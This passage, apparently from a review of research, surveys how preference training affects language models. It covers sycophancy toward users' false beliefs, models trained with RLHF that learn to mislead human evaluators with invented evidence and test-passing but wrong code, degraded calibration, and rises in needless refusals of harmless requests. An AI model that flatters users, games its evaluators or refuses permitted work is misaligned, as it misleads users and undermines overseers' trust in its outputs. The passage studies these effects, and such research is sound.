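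The developers had tuned all five assistants on human feedback, but the assistants had other things in common too, such as pretraining. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from those features:

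$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much the feature counts. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Training on this data would therefore reward both agreement and accuracy to some degree, and the two conflict only when the user is wrong.

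To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that endorsed or corrected each one. To make the endorsements as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

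These figures come from a stress test and don't measure how often raters reward falsehoods in ordinary use. Some of the 95 per cent probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections gave no reasons. The crowd workers also could not look anything up, which made their task harder. But they were judging somebody else's misconception, and a person who held the belief might have chosen the endorsement more often.

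### Optimisation in both directions

Sharma and colleagues next optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model. When they used best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates, the assistant deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated wrong poets' names less often. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model but a different starting model and different prompts. During that training, the assistant repeated wrong names more often, and its comments on users' texts became more biased.

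The reward model did not remove as much sycophancy as it could have. It selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring. In a harder test, they asked a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers. On the most difficult misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the answers Claude 2's reward model chose were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for a selector that always favoured the truth.

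The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. They also noted that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

### What people's choices reward

An assistant should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit at Meta of three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid, then scored the answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human judges about 92 per cent of the time.

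| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Community Alignment collects judgements from people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. Its judgements show almost no preference for answers that agree with the user, so asking people what they like doesn't inevitably produce that preference.

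Much of the preference in the other two sets is for agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. For the same kind of claim, the difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that approval of agreement could mislead a model even when the user is right. If most users in the data are right, the model may learn that agreeing earns a reward without learning to check their claims.

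### What reward models and AI judges add

A reward model can also pick up preferences that people don't have, or exaggerate the ones they do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers to add one feature, such as jargon or flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In the flattery test, users expressed an opinion and one version of the answer praised them for it. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and four open reward models preferred it at a similar rate, but often not in the same pairs. The models contradicted the majority of people in about 40 per cent of the flattery pairs, and in more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness.

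*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model's scores before and after it was tuned on Anthropic's comparisons. Before tuning, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards, as intended, it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The tuned model also gave higher scores to eloquent and positive text, which the researchers classed as unintended.

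The reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26 per cent of pairs. Some of these human labels may be doubtful, because GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34 per cent of the time on pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after tuning.

AI judges may favour flattering answers more than people do. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Telling a judge to avoid sycophancy doesn't always work. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), AI models judged answers with guidance from Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. Sycophancy still counted in an answer's favour when Google's Gemma was the judge. It made almost no difference with Qwen, a Chinese model, and counted against the answer with OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

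The wording of a judge's instructions can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive qualities that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude to write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria, and separately with criteria for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original criteria and 36.9 per cent with the opposite ones. The gap was small, but it grew throughout training and appeared for all 20 qualities. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the original criteria led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite ones in some cases and less in others.

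### How training turns a score into a habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimising a reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. They start from the solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. The result is then divided by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

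Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The starting model's rate of agreement is the average of $A$, written $\mathbb{E}[A]$. After training, the rate is $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

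with all averages taken over the starting model's answers. Since $Z$ is positive, agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than the others.

Suppose the meal-delivery founder writes that the plan makes money on every customer. The starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time and corrects the mistake 60 per cent of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1.0 and correcting earns 0.5. At β = 1, agreement gets a weight of $0.4 \times e^{1.0}$, or about 1.09, and correction gets $0.6 \times e^{0.5}$, or about 0.99. Agreement's share therefore rises from 40 per cent to 1.09 out of 2.08, or about 52 per cent.

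| Rewards | Start | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing 1.0, correcting 0.5 | 40% | 52% | 64% | 99% |
| Agreeing 0.5, correcting 1.0 | 40% | 29% | 20% | 0.4% |

The second row uses the same training method with the rewards swapped, and the model ends up agreeing less. Optimisation strengthens whichever behaviour the reward favours and has no built-in tendency towards sycophancy.

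When optimisation is weak, the condition becomes simpler. For small β, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and the last bracket is the difference between the average rewards. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the example, β = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, an increase of 1.2 percentage points.

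The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the false belief. This effectively protects a model confident in its knowledge, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, but only while optimisation is fairly weak. A model that starts by agreeing 2 per cent of the time would agree 3 per cent of the time at β = 1, but 75 per cent at β = 10.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers receive 0 and the tenth, written in a charming style, receives 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.5, and at β = 0.2 agreement falls slightly, from 40 to 39 per cent. At β = 1 it rises to 79 per cent, nearly all of it in the charming style. A developer that tested only weak optimisation would not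 have seen this increase.

The same arithmetic shows how far training could amplify the small preferences in Meta's audit. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in Chatbot Arena and in Anthropic's data. If that held for every such pair, the reward gap would be about 0.36. At β = 4, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the more agreeable kind 81 per cent of the time. In Community Alignment, people chose the more agreeable answer about 52 per cent of the time, which would lead the model to give it 60 per cent of the time. Real data are less uniform, and a good reward model might learn to favour agreement only where the user is right.

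### How raters' bias reaches the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to people's choices using pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and there are enough data, this average equals the reward gap. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the agreeing answer about 62 per cent of the time.

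Even if raters choose agreement over correction most of the time, the reward model may not favour it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.1, because the rare lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so the reward model would favour correction on average. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the choices poorly, raters' bias towards agreement is sure to produce a reward gap only when it exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the fitting error.

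Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They expect the second reason to matter more when the person judging an answer also wrote the question. They therefore predict that this kind of feedback will produce more sycophantic models, though they present this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. Thumbs-up and heart reactions are feedback of this kind. If they are right, developers who replace raters with users gain judges who know what they meant to ask but are less likely to notice their own mistakes.

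### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a mistaken hint or a challenge to the model's answer. In one question, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

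Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, with similar shares for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell on the others. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version it came from.

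The 30 to 40 per cent may partly reflect a preference for a warmer tone. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, so these answers may have sounded warmer as well as being wrong. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The finding that most questions favoured correction helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy rise on some tasks and fall on others.

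### Subtracting a penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of answers that endorse a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. For a given question, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average among the corrections. In the meal-delivery example λ is 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and keeps agreement at 40 per cent however strong the optimisation. With the rewards swapped, λ is zero and training goes ahead unchanged. The researchers prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. Calculating a penalty for every question would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty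 that holds agreement steady on average.

The proposal has a limited aim, since a model that agreed with false beliefs 40 per cent of the time before training would still do so afterwards. It also requires a developer to know which users are mistaken and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement by omission. A developer who could do both could reward correct answers instead. If the detector makes mistakes, training may exploit them. The researchers haven't tested the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a score for agreement made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

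Related corrections have had mixed results. *From Constitutions to Control* reports that penalising sycophancy made three models' feedback on a text less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even for types of text excluded from training. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on added examples in which the flattering answer was marked as worse. The reward models then picked flattering answers less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because they had already picked such answers slightly less often than people did.

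Correcting one fault can also encourage another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a reward model that can no longer favour long answers may rely more on other features that tend to go with approval, most likely sycophancy and a confident tone. Developers who have corrected for length should therefore check for sycophancy again.

### Models that agree before preference tuning

Training on preferences can't be the only source of sycophancy, because some models are sycophantic before that training. Early evidence on this was inconsistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

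Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gathered more systematic evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, testing three open models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, and how often it was socially sycophantic, for example by validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

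| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
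| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and reduced it in another four. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. Social sycophancy rose far more between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's biggest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after the preference stage.

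These results rule out preference tuning as the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but they may understate its role. Tülu 3 already sided with users 84.8 per cent of the time, which left little room for an increase, but the rise to 92.0 per cent still doubled the odds that it would agree. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other models, themselves preference-tuned, wrote much of the supervised data. People's liking for agreement could have reached the supervised stage through that data.

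Huang and Cai (2026) reached a similar conclusion about averages in a much larger survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which covered 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, and supplied a verdict as though the model had already given it. A user then disagreed. In most of the histories, models were already giving way to the user before post-training, which covers every stage after pretraining. Post-training then raised the average tendency to give way in some histories and lowered it in others.

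But the preference stage strongly influenced which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai used earlier versions of Tülu 3 8B to predict which questions the finished model would give way on. Knowing how the model behaved just after its preference stage removed 85 per cent of the remaining error in those predictions, compared with only 19 per cent for a different model trained from the same base. Preference tuning can therefore change which users get a misleading answer even when the average score barely changes.

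In one pipeline, the preference stage also had a large effect on the average. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 3 7B that its correct answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong. The model gave in 12 per cent of the time before the preference stage and 32 per cent afterwards. The official Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in. In their own test, Yang and colleagues also found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers more often after the preference stage and Tülu 3 less often, so the two studies disagree mainly about how much OLMo 3 changed.

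The preference data for OLMo 3 contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to pressure. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6 per cent. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

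No human had judged those pairs. The developers had assumed the larger model's answers were better, so the result doesn't show whether people like agreement. But it does mean that removing every flattering answer from a preference dataset may not stop the training from making a model more sycophantic.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user before that user's message, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Users could therefore find an assistant more flattering once it begins to remember them.

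## Whether preferred answers are also more accurate: models compared before and after tuning

People can approve of a wrong answer even when it doesn't flatter them, for instance because it cites a convincing figure they have no time to check. Training on approval might therefore make wrong answers more persuasive without making them less common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions.

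### More approval, but no more right answers

In the reading task, a model received a long passage, a question about it and two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and there were 34 tests on average.

The researchers started from open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They fine-tuned each on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who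 in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

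| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while the share of answers that were actually correct barely changed.

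The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers to reading questions before RLHF with the task-specific reward, and about 65% afterwards. They calculated both rates only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the later version making its mistakes on harder questions.

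After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more relevant to the question, and it no longer switched sides halfway through an argument. Its programs were more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones, compared with 58.3 per cent for the one written before.

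### Objections and a failed replication

The time limit matters a great deal because evaluators had only three minutes, while a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,750 words) takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Their accuracy was not much better than chance before RLHF, and it fell below chance after RLHF with the task-specific reward. Someone who had read the passage would probably have caught more errors, though people often ask an assistant about a document to avoid reading it. The programming result also rests on only ten students, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

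Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training itself, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code, reran part of the experiment, and found that the code cut the passages off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Even before reinforcement learning, the model chose option B 88.5 per cent of the time. Under these conditions, the model had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

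Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a reasoning step before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance.

The replication did not repeat the human evaluation, so the repaired model's remaining errors might still be more convincing than before. It also did not rerun the other two experiments, but it found that the original study's code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could by itself encourage dense code. Chandna and colleagues report the original study's first author as explaining that the reward model was not given the passage because human judges in earlier work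 had not seen the whole story either.

The original study is therefore weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning in general than about training in which neither the model nor the judge can find out what is true. Such conditions are plausible, since a rater who gets a few minutes to judge a tax question outside their expertise is in much the same position as that judge.

### Five aspects of trustworthiness

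Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured a wider range of effects and separated the stages of training. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the original Llama 7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or DPO.

| Aspect | What the test measured | Average result | Where most of the change occurred |
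|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failing to recognise that an act is wrong | Improved: 56.8% before, 38.3% after reinforcement learning, 40.3% after DPO | Supervised stage, with further gains from preference training |
| Toxicity | Offensive continuations of provocative sentences | No clear change | Slight rise at the supervised stage, then a fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | Worse: from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised stage |
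| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Worse: accuracy fell by a quarter | Supervised stage |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | Worse: leaks rose by 12% | Preference stage |

A greater tendency to say yes may explain both the ethics and bias results. Every act in the ethics test was wrong, so a model passed by saying yes, the act is against human morality. In the bias test, a model failed by agreeing with a stereotype. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore improve on the ethics test and get worse on the bias test. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the bias result arose because training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. Including some innocent acts in the ethics test could have shown whether the models had become better at recognising wrongdoing.

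The loss of truthfulness came mostly from imitating preferred answers rather than learning to choose between pairs. By contrast, InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score rose mainly at the preference stage. The two studies used different data, judges and models, any of which could explain the difference.

### Accuracy in newer open models

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and general knowledge after each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

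| Model | Test | Base | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 | GSM8K: school mathematics | 32.4 | 65.9 | 82.2 | 88.2 |
| | MATH500: competition mathematics | 15.7 | 30.6 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| | MMLU: general knowledge | 41.5 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| | MMLU-Pro: harder knowledge | 25.3 | 33.8 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 | GSM8K | 30.8 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| | MATH500 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
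| | MMLU | 35.8 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 15.0 | 25.9 | 27.3 | 28.6 |

The preference stage raised accuracy in every row, by 9.5 to 16.3 points in mathematics and 1.4 to 6.3 points in general knowledge. The smallest gains could be due to chance, since each test used only 200 questions, but the gains in mathematics are large enough to show that training on comparisons can make a model more accurate.

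Effects on truthfulness are smaller and depend on the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports TruthfulQA scores for the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with DPO on several public datasets. The model scored 42.1 before DPO, 44.4 after training on Tülu's data and 41.6 after training on a set of coding preferences. The preference stage makes little difference to some abilities. In a recall test described in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times out of 400 as a base model, 58 times after supervised fine-tuning and 49 times after DPO.

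### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation helps raters notice that its answer is wrong. They showed raters each answer with and without the explanation, and classed a wrong answer as deceptive if it had fooled raters without the explanation. On school mathematics, raters who saw Tülu 3.1's explanations caught 71.7 per cent of the deceptive errors after the supervised stage and 60.2 per cent after the preference stage. For the other errors, the figure fell from 87.2 to 82.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that preference training made the explanations more fluent, removing signs of error.

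Because the model also made fewer mistakes, the total number that raters missed probably fell. Out of 1,000 questions, the supervised version would answer 341 wrongly, and raters would miss about 70 of these errors if the two kinds of error were equally common. After the preference stage, the model would answer 178 wrongly and raters would miss about 51. On general knowledge, the same calculation gives almost no change, from 161 missed errors to 156.

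The raters in this comparison were language models. In a separate check, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without the explanations and 80.9 per cent with them. The language models' ratings agreed only moderately with the students'. The remaining errors may also have been harder to catch because the questions were harder. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same questions.

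### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by asking a model the same question 50 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. Base models were usually well calibrated when they answered without reasoning step by step. The researchers argue that this is because next-token training penalises a model for giving an answer more probability than it deserves. Preference training has no such penalty. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained with DPO, a form of preference training, was much worse calibrated than the base and supervised versions.

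The RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and A is right on 60 per cent of such questions. The reward model scores A higher by 0.5, and the reward counts four times as much as the penalty for moving away from the starting model (an optimisation strength of β = 4). Training then multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e^{4 \times 0.5}$, or about 7.4. The model ends up giving A 92 per cent of the time, although A is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

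In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this across the training stages of Tülu 3, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Share of all questions | Base | Supervised | Preference | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
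| Confident and wrong | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Errors as a share of confident answers | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. But confident right answers also became nearly four times as common, so the last row is a fairer summary. Some of the 13 per cent is to be expected, because the probability of a whole answer is lower than the average for its tokens. For example, three tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.86. Even so, high confidence became a less reliable sign that the answer was right. The supervised and checkable-reward stages contributed to this as well as the preference stage. It is unclear from the study whether accuracy improved, because Mistral 7B becomes less accurate after tuning in one table and more accurate in another.

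The training method seems to affect calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on the same data in three ways. The model was well calibrated after supervised training, but not after DPO or reinforcement learning.

Most users never see these probabilities and can judge confidence only from what an assistant writes. The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites a finding that RLHF made token probabilities less accurate but made numerically stated confidence more accurate. It also cites evidence that reward models score tentative wording below plain statements. Raters' instructions can instead encourage hedging, as they did when InstructGPT hedged about the cannonball and the pumpkin. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reinforcement learning partly restored the accuracy of reasoning models'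 stated confidence on factual questions.

Preference training can also make a model worse at detecting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8 per cent of its own errors before DPO and about 45 per cent afterwards, even though its accuracy improved.

### Needless refusals

Training a model to avoid harmful answers can make it refuse harmless requests, but the size of the effect varies widely. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that DPO on safety data raised needless refusals in Llama 3 8B from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent and reduced the score for harmful answers on one test from 50 to 17 per cent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, needless refusals rose from 5.2 to 34.8 per cent, while harmful answers on the same test fell from 34 per cent to zero.

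The rate can also fall. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares models after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |

Llama refused more of both kinds of request, and Qwen refused fewer of both. DPO seems to have changed how cautious these models were overall without making them much better at telling the two kinds apart. Both studies used data chosen for safety, so they are weak evidence about training on general preferences. In Meta's heart experiment, which used a general reward, false refusals hardly changed.

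### Variety of answers

Tuned models tend to give similar answers each time they receive the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt with 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

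| Version | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Preference training reduced variety far more in the Instruct version than in the Think version, which already had little. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources.

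Less variety in a model's answers is sometimes a sign of improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes has fewer ways to answer. On one programming test, only 38 per cent of the loss in variety remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent remained, so most of that loss came from less variety among the correct answers.

In creative writing, both the Think and Instruct versions lost 63 per cent of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. One person asking for a story would probably be happier with the tuned model, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all used the same prompt might find the stories rather alike. Paired comparisons can't detect this similarity across users' answers, because each one includes only two answers.

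### Rewarding what turns out to be right

If judges approve wrong answers because they can't spot the errors, one remedy is to collect their judgement after the outcome is known, such as whether a program works. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this by rewarding true correctness instead of imitated human approval. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Chandna and colleagues' increase from 49 to 72 per cent also came partly from giving the reward model the passage it needed to check an answer. Neither experiment asked users to reconsider their ratings after acting on an answer, which would be the closest equivalent for a question about a business plan.

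When developers can't establish which answer is true, they can at least keep training from inflating the model's confidence. Ordinary DPO can widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one indefinitely. Huang and colleagues capped this gap according to how uncertain the model is. After several passes through the training data, Mistral 7B trained this way made up to 35.3 per cent fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO, or 850 fewer out of about 2,400, and kept its scores on general reasoning. Measures applied after training, such as asking the model to review its answer, removed at most about 8 per cent of confident errors when they had to preserve nearly all the correct answers.

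Another approach is to mark likely errors for the reader. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in an explanation and add a note beside any that was false or unverifiable. Raters' ability to judge factual answers rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style had no consistent benefit.

### From small open models to commercial assistants

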